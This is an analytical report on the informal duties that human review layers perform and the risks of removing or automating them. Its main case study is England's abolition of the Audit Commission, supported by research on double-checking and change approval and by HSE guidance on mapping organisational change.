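# Finding the undocumented duties of human reviewers before removing them

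## What a review layer does beyond its written job

A review layer is a group of people whose written job is to check the work of other people or machines, before or after it takes effect. Examples include auditors who go through a council's accounts, inspectors on a production line, the second radiologist who reads a breast X-ray, and programmers who read a colleague's code before it goes live. Organisations set up these layers to catch errors. They remove them because the reviewers cost money, slow the work down or seldom seem to find anything, or because a machine can now do the checking. Increasingly that machine is an AI system, and sometimes an AI system also drafted the work.

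Reviewers usually do more than any document records, and their colleagues tend to learn what the extra work was only after it stops. This happened to the British government when it closed the Audit Commission, the body that appointed the auditors of English councils.

### Duties and dependants

A formal duty is something that a job description, procedure, contract or law assigns to the reviewers. An informal duty is something the reviewers do, or bring about by being there, that no document assigns to them. A dependant is a person, team, system or outside body that relies on a duty, knowingly or not.

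A newspaper's copy editors read each article after the reporter finishes it and before it is printed. Their job description might list spelling, grammar, house style and headlines. On an ordinary evening they may also remember that a man in the third paragraph threatened to sue last year, notice that the business pages have the same story, and show a new reporter how to attribute an accusation. Reporters may write more carefully simply because they know these editors will read their work. Readers and reporters depend on the copy editors, and so does the newspaper's lawyer, who sees three risky articles a week and may not realise that the copy editors picked them out of three hundred.

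The owner of this newspaper could remove the desk in four ways. The simplest is to abolish it, so that articles go from the reporter to print without anyone reviewing them. All of the desk's duties then stop on the same day, which at least makes the cause of later problems easy to guess.

The owner could instead automate the review desk. The software would then perform the formal duties that somebody wrote into its specification, but it would perform the informal ones only by chance.

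If the desk reviews only a sample of articles, say one in twenty, some of the editors stay in the building, where they can still answer the phone and draw on what they remember, so much of the informal work can continue. But a sample can easily miss rare errors. If three articles in a year contain a dangerous libel, a random sample of one in twenty misses all three with probability 0.95³, or about 86%.

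Finally, the owner could make reporters check their own work. This removes the independent check, so a reporter who misunderstood a court ruling will reread the mistake and see nothing wrong with it. The change looks like the safest one on paper because someone is still assigned to each formal duty.

### Why the written job falls short

The best-known terms for the gap between what an institution is for and what it does come from *Manifest and Latent Functions*, by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1957). Manifest functions are consequences that help a group or institution adapt and that the participants intend. Latent functions also help it adapt, but they are "unintended and unrecognized". His example was the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. A meteorologist can establish that the ceremony does not produce rain, but it does bring scattered members of the group together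 for a common activity, and Merton thought this might be what it does for them. Many observers would miss this because they would call the ceremony superstition and look no further. Similarly, a copy desk's corrections per hour may be measured accurately, but a manager who judges the desk by that figure can miss what else it does.

Merton's industrial example was the Hawthorne studies at the Western Electric company. For about two and a half years, the investigators varied the lighting and measured the workers' output, which rose in both the group whose lighting they changed and the control group. They only later began to ask how the experiment itself was affecting the workers' relations with one another and with the people running the test room, and to keep a daily log of everything that happened there. Merton's illustration shows that competent people can spend years studying the wrong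 variable, but it doesn't show how common latent functions are.

Merton's distinction does not quite match the one between formal and informal duties. He sorted by intention and recognition, whereas formal and informal duties differ in whether someone wrote them down. An editor who calls the lawyer about a risky article knows what she is doing, and the duty is informal only because no document mentions it. The reporters' extra care may be latent in Merton's full sense. Someone looking for undocumented duties can learn about the call by asking the editor, but she may not know about the reporters' extra care. Merton also allowed for dysfunctions, which are consequences that make a system work less well. If reporters stop checking names because the desk will do it, that is an undocumented effect of review, but not one worth preserving.

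The sociologists Star and Strauss (1999) argued in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People recognize work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and these indicators vary with the setting. Reviewers' work has poor indicators. A correction shows on the draft, but nothing records an error that a reporter avoided because an editor had explained something the week before. The podcast Talking About Organizations, in its summary of the paper, distinguishes work where only the product is visible, work where only the worker is visible, and work where neither is. A copy desk can fit the first two categories at once, because readers see clean pages but not the editors who worked on them, while the accountants see the editors' salaries but not what they produce.

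Much of the hidden effort is what Strauss called articulation work, which is fitting tasks and people together and getting things back on course when the plan breaks down. On the copy desk, this might involve finding a reporter who is on a train, holding the page for ten minutes and warning the printers. A procedure for checking articles wouldn't mention this work, and the workers can't always describe it either. *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue that included Star and Strauss's paper, describes work as in a sense invisible to everyone except the people who do it, and says even they are not always aware of their own expertise. It adds that revealing work can do harm. An editor who quietly bends a deadline for a struggling colleague may well stop once the favour is recorded in a table.

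Safety scientists make a related distinction between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is the job as procedures describe it and as its planners and managers picture it. Work as done is what people do when time is short, information is missing and two rules conflict. The adjustments they make need not be misconduct, and they often keep the operation going. Trade unions rely on this fact in a work-to-rule, a protest in which employees follow the written procedures to the letter and output falls. A manager who designs a replacement for a review layer from its procedures is replacing the work as imagined, and may leave out the adjustments reviewers make.

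### Hyrum's law

Software engineers describe this problem more bluntly, from the side of those who depend on a system. A program usually offers its services to other programs through an API (application programming interface), a published set of commands with promises about what each will do. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is about everything outside those promises. Google's book on software engineering states that once an API has enough users, it does not matter what the contract promises: "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody."

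The book's example is the hash table, a way of storing items for quick retrieval that generally doesn't guarantee the order in which they come back. Programmers who see the same order each time write code that relies on it, often without noticing, and the code breaks when somebody improves the table. Some programming languages therefore shuffle the order on purpose, but some code came to rely on the shuffling too, using it as a crude source of random numbers.

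Google warns that removing a system altogether will reveal unexpected dependants, and that some teams do not know they rely on the old system. Removing a single field can have the same effect. In The Bootstrapped Founder's *Hyrum's Law*, a developer recounts taking an ID field out of a product for teachers, then finding that the teachers had been using it for notes on their students' favourite colours and siblings' names. The developer had to put the field back, and later built a proper place for notes.

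The law applies fairly directly to a team of reviewers. The job description takes the place of the contract, and the observable behaviour is whatever other people can see of the team or receive from it: its queue takes two days, it keeps a log of corrections, somebody answers its telephone after six, and its initials on a page mean that a second person has read it. The advertising department might plan around the two days, a trainer might build a course from the log, and the newspaper's libel insurer might base its price on the initials. In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers similarly describes backward compatibility (keeping existing users' arrangements working after a change) as a consideration in all kinds of systems, including some that are not software.

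The comparison has limits. The law applies to systems with a great many users, and a team that serves a single office has few, so probably nobody depends on most of its habits. Failures are also harder to notice among people than in software. Feathers observes that users complain when compatibility breaks, mostly quickly, and a program that loses a command it needs will usually stop or report an error. A lawyer who no longer receives the risky articles just has less work that week, and may not realize that anything has gone wrong.

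### The substitution myth

People who replace reviewers with a machine often also assume that it can take over the task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this belief the substitution myth. It underlies a design method that goes back to a 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts, who compared what people and machines each do better. A designer who uses the method splits a job into tasks and gives each one to a person or a machine, whichever does it better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that the method later became known as MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At".

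Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that such lists cannot improve coordination between people and machines. They saw automation's real effects as qualitative, because it "transforms human practice" and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Suppose the newspaper replaces most of its copy desk with a checking program. The program catches more misspellings than a tired editor does, so the list was right about spelling. But somebody now has to review the program's alerts, change its rules when the house style changes, and notice when it stops working. Reporters who trust it may give up rereading their own articles. The remaining editors see only what the program flags, so they no longer get the daily practice with ordinary copy that they used to learn what looks odd. The original list includes none of this because it covers only tasks that existed before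 the change.

Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. In the classic arrangement, the operator is still responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest cases, but gets less practice on ordinary ones.

A manager cannot use Dekker and Woods's argument to estimate how large the effects will be in a given office. The argument also predates machines that can read an article and discuss it. A current AI system could take on several of the copy desk's informal duties, such as flagging libel risks for the lawyer or spotting that two sections have the same story, but someone has to know about those duties before asking the system to do them.

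### Chesterton's fence, and when to stop looking

The usual advice about removing something you don't understand comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*. He imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence or gate across a road and proposes to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses to let him and sends him off to think. When the first reformer can come back and say he sees its use, the second may allow him to destroy it.

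A looser version in wide circulation is that you should never take a fence down until you know why somebody put it up. According to The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*, John F. Kennedy attributed that wording to Chesterton in a 1945 notebook. The difference matters a great deal for a review layer. The reason for setting up the layer is generally on file and matches its formal duties. The informal duties mostly developed later, without anyone planning them. A manager could satisfy Kennedy's version by reading the founding memorandum and still not know that the lawyer depends on the copy desk.

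Chesterton allowed that the fence might be removed. In the paragraph that follows, reprinted in Muehlenberg (2022), *On Chesterton's Fence*, he accepts that someone who knows how an institution arose may be able to say that its purposes were bad, have become bad, or "are no longer served". In passages collected in *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, Merton explains why campaigns to clean up American city politics seldom lasted. Political machines, the party organisations that ran many cities, gave poor residents help in a form they preferred to official welfare, and the reformers put nothing in its place. He concluded that abolishing a structure without providing another way to fulfil its functions is "doomed to failure". This is stronger than his evidence, since he had just said that such reforms were typically but not necessarily short-lived. He also held that different structures can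 fulfil the same function. If that is right, a newspaper that finds its copy desk serves a function must provide for that function, but can still decide whether the desk should perform it.

Neither Chesterton nor Merton explains when to stop looking for a review layer's hidden uses. Nobody can prove that a layer has no further uses, so a defender can always answer that the search has not gone far enough. In Patheos' *Chesterton’s Fence and Frost’s Wall*, a writer whose conservative mentor was fond of Chesterton's argument recalls that the standard of proof seemed to be "ever-shifting and ever-receding". A writer in Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton’s Fence* objects to people using the argument to defend the regulatory state. Applied without limit, the argument would justify keeping any review layer forever, including one that has not changed an outcome in years. Merton thought it premature to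 assume that every part of a social structure has a function.

The search also costs money, and so does each week in which the reviewers stay on while it continues. The sensible aim is therefore to find the duties at a reasonable cost, and to accept that some will remain unfound. A rough version of the calculation is to search for another week as long as

*p* × *L* > *c* + *k*

where *p* is the chance that the week brings to light a duty that would otherwise lapse, *L* is the loss that finding it would prevent, *c* is the cost of the week's search and *k* is what the organisation would have saved that week by retiring the layer. With invented figures, if the search costs £2,000 a week, the layer £10,000, and the typical loss is £200,000, then a one-in-ten chance of a discovery justifies another week (£20,000 against £12,000) and a one-in-twenty chance does not (£10,000 against £12,000).

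Both *p* and *L* are guesses, though *p* should fall as less turns up each week. *L* depends heavily on whether the organisation can undo the change. A newspaper that has moved its copy editors to other desks can move them back within days of the first libel letter. If it has dismissed them, it may have to recruit new editors, who won't remember the people in the news that the old ones did.

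## What organisations found after removing a review layer

The closure of the Audit Commission is unusually well documented because the British government, Parliament and several academics examined what happened afterwards. Most other removals leave little more than a few news reports.

### The abolition of the Audit Commission

The Commission began work in 1983, when it absorbed the District Audit Service, a body of public auditors dating from 1844. Its own staff did about 70% of the audits of English councils, and it hired private firms for the rest. It also wrote the code that all the auditors followed and published national studies of how well councils spent their money. Over the next two decades it took on more inspection work, until people saw it as a regulator as well as an auditor (Ferry, 2019, *Audit and Inspection of Local Authorities in England*). It scored councils on their performance,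 and the scores became league tables that many councils resented.

In August 2010 Eric Pickles, the Communities Secretary in a new coalition government, announced that he would disband the Audit Commission. *Eric Pickles to disband Audit Commission* (2010) sets out his department's reasons. Ministers believed that the Commission had come to report to government instead of to residents, and Pickles called it "the creature of the Whitehall state". They also expected to save £50 million a year. Under the plan, private firms would do all the audits, councils would choose their own auditors, and an "army of armchair auditors" among the public would hold councils to account for their spending. The Commission's audit staff moved to private firms in 2012, Parliament passed the Local Audit and Accountability Act in 2014, and the Commission closed in 2015.

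For a while the audits went on much as before. Bradley, Heald and Hodges (2022), in *Causes, consequences and possible resolution of the local authority audit crisis*, give the share of councils that met the deadline for audited accounts:

| Financial year | Deadline after the year's end | Audits on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | six months | 97% |
| 2016/17 | six months | 95% |
| 2017/18 | four months | 87% |
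| 2018/19 | four months | 57% |
| 2019/20 | eight months | 45% |
| 2020/21 | six months | 9% |

The figure for 2022/23 was 1%, according to *Local audit reform* (2024), a strategy from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, the successor to Pickles's department. In September 2023 auditors still had 918 opinions outstanding, some of them on accounts from 2015/16. The deadline changed several times, so the table's rows are not strictly comparable, but the drop from 87% to 57% happened under a single deadline and before the Covid pandemic.

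The Commission's contracts with audit firms may explain the delay between its closure and the collapse. The contracts outlived the Commission, and Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company set up by the councils' own association, managed them. The first contracts that PSAA awarded began with the 2018/19 accounts, the year of the sharp drop. Anyone who checked on the reform in 2017 would have found nearly every audit finishing on time.

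### What ministers dropped and what nobody took over

Ferry traced the Commission's functions to their new owners. The table adds three that had none.

| Duty | Owner after the closure |
|---|---|
| Writing the Code of Audit Practice | National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government |
| Appointing auditors and managing their contracts | PSAA, for the councils that opted in (nearly all of them) |
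| Overseeing the regulation of council auditors | Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company audit |
| Matching data to detect fraud | Cabinet Office |
| National studies of value for money | NAO, which planned about six a year (the Commission did 16 in 2009/10) |
| Inspecting and scoring councils | None, because ministers ended it |
| Leading the audit system as a whole | None |
| Backing auditors in disputes with councils | None |

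An orphaned duty is one that nobody owns once the review layer is gone. Nobody took over the job of scoring councils after the closure either, but ministers had deliberately ended it. They had said in 2010 that the inspections would stop, except in children's services and adult social care, where they thought the risk to the public was too great.

Leadership of the system is a harder case. Ferry found that Parliament deliberately split up the Commission's functions because MPs thought a single body had held too much power. Some NAO staff told him that "fragmentation" was a loaded word for an arrangement in which each body had a clear role. But the split created a new task, coordinating the separate bodies, which the Act assigned to no one. In 2020 Sir Tony Redmond, whom the government had asked in 2019 to review council audits, reported that the system had no leader. The Ministry of Housing,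 Communities and Local Government's *Local authority financial reporting and external audit* (2020), its response to Redmond, accepted that the framework needed improvement but defended the 2014 Act.

The missing leader might, for example, have coordinated the timing of audits. Councils and National Health Service bodies both end their financial year on 31 March, and the audit firms use the same staff for both. From 2017/18 the government brought the councils' deadline forward from September to July, which created a summer peak of work. Bradley and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that no regulator was coordinating the two sets of audits. Such coordination is articulation work in Strauss's sense, and it is easy to overlook when dividing an organisation into functions.

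The Commission had also protected auditors. An auditor who finds something seriously wrong at a council can publish a public interest report without waiting for the annual accounts. Auditors kept this power after the closure, as Pickles's department had promised. However, a council may fight such a report, and the Commission used to underwrite the cost of those disputes. Audit firms now bear the whole risk, including to their reputation. Redmond counted only four public interest reports between 2015 and 2020, and auditors had issued four more by the time Bradley and colleagues wrote. Bradley and colleagues describe a perception that firms have become less willing to publish, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall. If the perception is right, auditors kept the formal duty but became less willing to perform it because they had lost the Commission's support.

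For a doctoral thesis cited by Bradley and colleagues, Watson (2019) interviewed auditors who had moved from the Commission to private firms and still audited the same councils. She found that they were doing less work than before, though enough to meet the minimum standards, and paying more attention to whether the client was satisfied.

Another loss was the ability to investigate all councils at once. When Iceland's banks collapsed in October 2008, English councils stood to lose nearly £1 billion. Commission staff visited a sample of councils, gathered data from the auditors, and published their findings in 2009. Between 2016/17 and 2018/19, councils took a different risk by spending £6.6 billion on commercial property to earn income, often with cheap loans from a government lender. The NAO investigated, but it could not commission work from the councils' auditors or compel councils to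 provide data. It relied on a commercial data set and did not assess whether councils had taken on too much risk. Ministers had announced that the Commission's research would end and expected the NAO to do more of it, but they did not give the NAO the access that the Commission's researchers had used.

A wider range of people and institutions depended on the audits than the armchair auditors Pickles had in mind. Bradley and colleagues note that few people read council accounts directly. But a council's finance director could use a timely audit to resist political pressure from councillors. The ministry relied on audited accounts for assurance that councils were spending money properly, so it had abolished a body it depended on. The Treasury combines councils' figures with those of the rest of the public sector in the Whole of Government Accounts. *Government accounts disclaimed again over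 local audit gaps* (Eichler, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the NAO declined to give an opinion on these accounts for 2024–25, which auditors call a disclaimer, because of the problems with council accounts.

In the foreword to the 2024 strategy, the local government minister wrote that "we have lost a key part of our early warning system" for council finances. The minister's party had been in opposition for the whole period and had a reason to emphasise the damage. But the strategy did not propose bringing back the old Commission, which it described as too expansive and distrusted by councils. It attributed the loss of warning mainly to the audit backlog. Bradley and colleagues also blame the end of the Commission's own studies and assessments.

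### Other causes of the late audits

The collapse had causes other than the closure. Local audit fees fell by about 42% in cash terms between 2015 and 2019, while the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government estimated that fees for central government and large listed companies rose by 20%. Few firms bid for the PSAA contracts, and those that did competed largely on price. By 2020 three firms were doing more than 80% of the work. Council audit had an ageing workforce and less prestige within the firms than company audit. The 2019/20 accounts were the first for which a shortage of qualified auditors was given as a reason for delay.

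Auditing councils also became harder. Councils set up companies and bought property, which complicated their accounts, and the Financial Reporting Council became stricter with auditors. When it first inspected major local audits, it examined 15 and found that 60% needed improvement. Some councils submitted poor accounts, perhaps partly because English councils' spending had fallen by about a fifth in real terms in the decade after 2009/10. The pandemic then disrupted the work of both councils and auditors.

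Some of these causes are hard to separate from the closure. It was partly meant to cut the cost of audit, and because the Commission's audit staff had moved to private firms, no public auditors were available when those firms ran short of people. The pandemic and most of the budget cuts would have happened anyway. The lack of a leader probably made the other problems worse, because someone responsible for the system could have noticed the low fees, the shortage of auditors and the badly timed deadline, and tried to correct them. Redmond found that nobody had assessed in ten years what it would cost to audit each council in line with its risks. That period began before the Commission closed, so the closure doesn't explain all of the neglect.

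Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which kept their public audit bodies, offer a rough comparison. Their councils also lost funding, but Bradley and colleagues conclude that they avoided England's crisis. They followed the same borrowing guidance as English councils but did not rush into commercial property. The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Local Government Auditor’s Report 2026* records clean audit opinions for all 11 councils there for 2024–25. The comparison favours keeping the public auditors, but England's hundreds of councils are harder to oversee than Northern Ireland's 11, which account for a very small part of public spending. The Scottish government also softened the cuts.

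### The Local Audit Office

The government cleared the backlog by setting dates by which overdue audits had to end, whether or not the auditor had finished. The date was 13 December 2024 for all years up to 2022/23. As a result, many audits ended with a disclaimer, meaning the auditor gave no opinion on the accounts.

Parliament then created the Local Audit Office under an act that came into force in April 2026. The office will coordinate the system, appoint auditors and oversee the quality of their work, according to the government's guidance page, also called *Local audit reform*. Eichler (2026), in *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*, reported its launch on 1 December 2026 and said it would take on its full responsibilities in stages until April 2027. The Secretary of State can ask it to examine councils that are persistently late or produce inadequate accounts.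 It is too early to tell whether the office works.

The office's remit separates the two kinds of loss fairly clearly. The office takes on the leadership that nobody had been responsible for, and ministers also plan to allow public provision of audit again. They have not asked it to score every council each year, as the Commission once did. A government of a different party reviewed what Pickles had ended and chose not to restore most of the inspection regime, which suggests that ministers in 2010 understood that part of their decision better than the rest.

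Residents who check the information councils publish have not replaced professional auditors. Under the 2014 Act, councils had to publish information set out in transparency codes so that residents could hold them to account. In November 2026 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026) opened a consultation on abolishing the 2015 code while keeping a separate one for smaller authorities.

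### Boeing's quality inspectors

Boeing's plan to cut quality inspectors is a less complete case. After a mechanic finishes a job, an inspector checks it and signs the record. In 2019 Boeing planned to remove up to 900 inspector jobs. It argued that many of these second checks seldom found anything, and that better-designed processes and tools that measure their own work, such as a wrench that records how tightly it has turned a bolt, could make them unnecessary.

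The machinists' union objected that Boeing was removing a second person's check and asking mechanics to vouch for their own work. The objection could be right even though the union also had members' jobs to protect. A wrench can record the force on a bolt without detecting that it is the wrong bolt or that the next one is missing.

Boeing has since said that it reinstated the checks it had removed and did not reduce the number of inspector roles. If so, the removal was never completed, and the case is not evidence of how a factory performs with 900 fewer inspectors. The reinstatement is only weak evidence that the checks mattered, because a manufacturer under pressure from regulators and customers may well bring back a check that rarely catches anything if its absence would be hard to defend.

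The evidence does not establish a link between the plan and the accident of January 2024, when a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. US accident investigators found that workers at the factory had opened the plug to allow a repair and closed it again without the bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, and without a record the system did not require an inspection of the refitted plug. More inspectors would not by themselves have changed that. One might have noticed the missing bolts while walking past, which is the kind of undocumented work this report covers, but nobody can say how likely that was.

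### Jobs that companies cut for AI and restored

Several companies have cut jobs because of AI and then changed their minds, though few of these cases involve reviewers. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank in Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. The bank reversed the decision that August, apologised, and admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant to whether the roles were redundant.

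Those employees answered customers' questions and did not check anyone's work, so the case is weak evidence about review. It does show an organisation misjudging its need for a team, even though calls are easy to count. That mistake became clear within weeks of the team's replacement, but a similar mistake about reviewers could go unnoticed for much longer because the errors they catch are harder to count.

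Ford's recruitment of 350 experienced engineers, also cited in accounts of companies reconsidering AI, is a more relevant case. Senior engineers commonly check other people's designs and can recognise familiar faults. But they also design things themselves, so the number hired does not show how much of their work is review.

The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers, and 32% reported rehiring after job cuts that they connected with AI. Robert Half earns money by finding workers for employers, so it has an interest in saying that companies have cut too deeply. The figure also covers all kinds of jobs, and companies can rehire for other reasons, such as growth in demand. The survey suggests that such reversals are fairly common, but it doesn't measure how many happened because a departed employee had been doing undocumented work.

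### Reviews that added little

However, other evidence suggests that some expensive review layers achieve very little, at least in their formal duty.

In many companies, programmers need approval from a manager or board outside their team before they can change a running system. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) draws on four years of surveys of people who build and run software, conducted by the research programme DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment). It compares how organisations approved changes with how quickly they delivered software and how often their changes failed. External approval was associated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 survey also found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

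This finding applies only to approval by people outside the team. Teams whose members reviewed one another's changes did well, as did teams with no approval process. A colleague who knows the program is more likely to spot a mistake than a board that meets once a week to read summaries of dozens of changes. Waiting for approval can also do harm, because developers tend to save up their changes, and a large batch is harder to check and to undo.

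The surveys have weaknesses. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and organisations chose their own approval processes. A bank may require a board to approve changes because its systems are fragile. If the board reduced the bank's failure rate to the average, the survey would show no benefit even though the board had prevented failures. Forsgren and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that external approval prevents failures, but do not rule out that it does in some organisations.

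Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for every study that measured the effect of this practice or how often staff complied with it. They found 13, of which three were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only compliance. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. The team concluded that the evidence was insufficient, so the review does not show that the second check is useless.

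Westbrook and colleagues (2021) later ran a larger study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, in nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how each check took place. A separate reviewer, who did not know which doses had received a second check, compared the observations with the patients' records to identify errors.

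Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses nearly always carried one out. But the second nurse worked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In another 3,296 cases, which the researchers call primed checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the result, such as the dose she had already worked out. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

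Where policy required the double-check, it made no statistically significant difference to errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely with a double-check, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. The interval is wide partly because few doses went without a complete check. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

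The result was different where the check was optional. Nurses still asked for one in 416 of 1,577 cases, and those doses were less likely to contain an error (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may have asked for help at the right moments, and colleagues may look harder when asked a real question than when completing a routine. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with. The study could not separate these explanations, but the contrast is a reason to consider keeping selected checks before abolishing all of them.

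Neither line of research measured informal duties. For example, the second nurse might teach a new colleague how to prepare an unfamiliar drug, and members of a change board might learn from one another that two teams plan to restart the same system that night. The results can help a hospital or software company judge the value of the formal check, but not of these informal duties.

### Ceremonial review

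A primed check that the hospital records as a double-check is close to ceremonial review, which is recorded as done but hardly ever changes an outcome. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. The second nurse has her own patients, trusts her colleague, and has just heard the answer she is supposed to work out for herself. The hospital asked for a second signature, which she can give without working out the answer.

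Some signs of ceremonial review appear in ordinary records. Reviewers approve nearly everything, without comments or corrections. They approve long documents within a minute, or forty documents just before a deadline. Mistakes found later had passed review, and nobody asked why. Finding other signs requires watching the work or talking to the reviewers. Reviewers may see the author's conclusion before they form a view, or lack the time or authority to refuse. It is also informative if several of them cannot remember the last time they stopped something.

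A low rate of corrections is not proof by itself. Suppose that the copy desk at the newspaper reads 300 articles a week and corrects serious mistakes in six of them. Perhaps 2% of the articles contained such a mistake and the desk caught them all. Perhaps 20% did and the desk caught one in ten. In both cases the log shows six corrections, since

300 × 0.02 × 1 = 300 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 6

In the first case the desk is excellent, and in the second it lets 54 bad articles a week into print. To tell them apart, someone has to find out how many mistakes the reviewers missed, either by having another person reread a sample or by planting errors. Even a desk that finds nothing might be preventing mistakes, because reporters take extra care when they know their work will be checked.

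A review can also be useful in other ways when its formal check adds nothing. A change board may approve every request and still be the only place where support staff hear what is about to change. The organisation could end the approvals and keep a short weekly notice. If it ends the meeting without asking who relies on it, support staff will learn about changes from customers. An organisation that finds a formal check adds nothing should therefore make a limited search for informal duties.

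### How far the cases can be trusted

Failed removals are easier to find than successful ones. When council audits collapsed, ministers, parliamentary committees and academics wrote about it at length. A company that abolishes an approval step and never misses it has little reason to tell anyone. Unions publicise cuts that go wrong, as they did at Boeing and Commonwealth Bank, while employers prefer to talk about savings.

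This can badly distort the picture. If 50 of 1,000 removals failed, and journalists reported 40 of the failures but only 10 of the 950 successes, someone who read all the reports would conclude that 80% of removals fail, when the true figure is 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A manager therefore cannot use the cases in the news to estimate how likely a given removal is to go wrong. The research on change approval and double-checking has less of this problem, because the researchers did not pick organisations where something had gone wrong. But it compares organisations or doses that had more review with those that had less, and does not track what happens when a review layer is removed.

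The Audit Commission case is more useful for showing how a removal can go wrong than how often removals fail. A formal duty can pass to a new owner without the support or access it depended on, and coordination between duties can be lost because it was not part of any one duty. Problems may take several years to appear, and by then many other things have changed. These are reasons to look for similar losses in other removals, whatever the overall failure rate.

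Even this case lacks good evidence on savings. The government raised its estimate from £50 million a year to £1.35 billion over ten years, partly by including savings from an inspection programme it had scrapped before announcing the closure. A parliamentary committee had asked for annual reports on the actual costs and savings, but the department replied in 2011 that this would not be practical. When Ferry examined the reform eight years later, nobody had monitored the savings.

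## Listing the duties and who depends on them

When ministers closed the Audit Commission, others took over most of its recorded functions, but nobody took over backing auditors in disputes or coordinating the new bodies. Companies that run chemical works, oil platforms and nuclear sites face the same problem whenever they cut or merge jobs. A lapsed task there can kill people, so these industries have a procedure for listing what everyone does before anyone leaves. The procedure needs few changes to suit review layers.

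A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to draft 2,000 claim decisions a week. Six auditors read every draft before the customer receives a letter. The reading takes all of their working time, 240 hours a week, and the managers want a second AI system to do it instead.

### Mapping people and tasks

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, found that companies often analysed organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to machinery. A manager might remove a supervisor without anyone asking what the supervisor did, even though an engineer had to show that moving a valve was safe. HSE's information sheet *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (CHIS7, 2003) sets out a remedy and explains how to monitor a change and, if necessary, reverse it. HSE still lists the sheet as core guidance for sites where a major accident could happen.

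The main tool is mapping, which starts with the company listing everyone the change will affect in both the existing and proposed organisations. At the insurer, these are the six auditors, the claims handlers who bring them questions, the complaints team, the engineers who maintain the drafting system, and any contractors.

The company then lists what each of these people does, the skill each task requires and the time it takes. The list should include work that produces nothing directly, such as communication and paperwork, and responsibilities outside a person's daily job, such as a role in an emergency. On paper, the insurer's auditors spend 7.2 minutes on each decision, which fills their week. If somebody sits with them and finds that reading a draft takes 5.4 minutes, reading accounts for only 180 of the 240 hours. The other 60 hours go on something not yet on the list.

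Next, the company compares the old organisation with the new one. It looks for tasks that nobody will do after the change, training that people will need, and tasks that one person may have to do at the same time. It also adds up each person's total workload, which is easy to forget when planners hand out tasks one by one. Suppose the insurer wants a senior claims handler to answer colleagues' questions about policy wording (10 hours a week), settle the drafts that the new system cannot decide (12 hours) and take over some difficult complaints (8 hours). Together, these tasks add 30 hours a week to a job that was already full-time.

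HSE wants the people who do the work to take part in the mapping, because they know "how it is really done". It also warns managers not to overlook a serious problem among the many natural complaints about the change. Telling the two apart is hard with reviewers, who know the list may affect whether they keep their jobs.

When a contractor takes over safety-critical work, HSE expects the company to remain an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise of its own to judge whether the work is good enough. An insurer that buys its checking system from a supplier is in much the same position, and the auditors the system would replace are probably the people best able to judge it now.

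### Upsets and emergencies

A new organisation may cover every task in an ordinary week and still be unable to cope when something goes wrong. HSE therefore recommends scenario assessments, in which the company works through how people in the new organisation would handle a foreseeable upset or emergency.

HSE's sheet refers to a method for doing this at chemical plants. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) developed it for HSE, which had noticed that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams, and described it in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*. According to the Energy Institute's guide to the method, *Safe staffing arrangements*, one part assesses whether staff could detect, diagnose and recover from a hazardous event, and the other compares how the site organises its staff with industry best practice. The method can show that a team is too small, but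 it does not calculate the right size.

A case from a factory in north-east Lincolnshire shows why the scenarios are useful. *Organisational Change* (Braben and Morris, 2019) describes how Cristal, which made white pigment there, proposed to combine two operating jobs that automation had changed. The operators, their managers and employee representatives all supported the idea. A review of the tasks confirmed that one person could do both jobs while the plant was running steadily. In some situations, however, that person would have had to work in two parts of the plant at once and would have responded slowly to hazardous conditions, so Cristal dropped the plan. Interviews alone would not have been enough, because everyone consulted was in favour.

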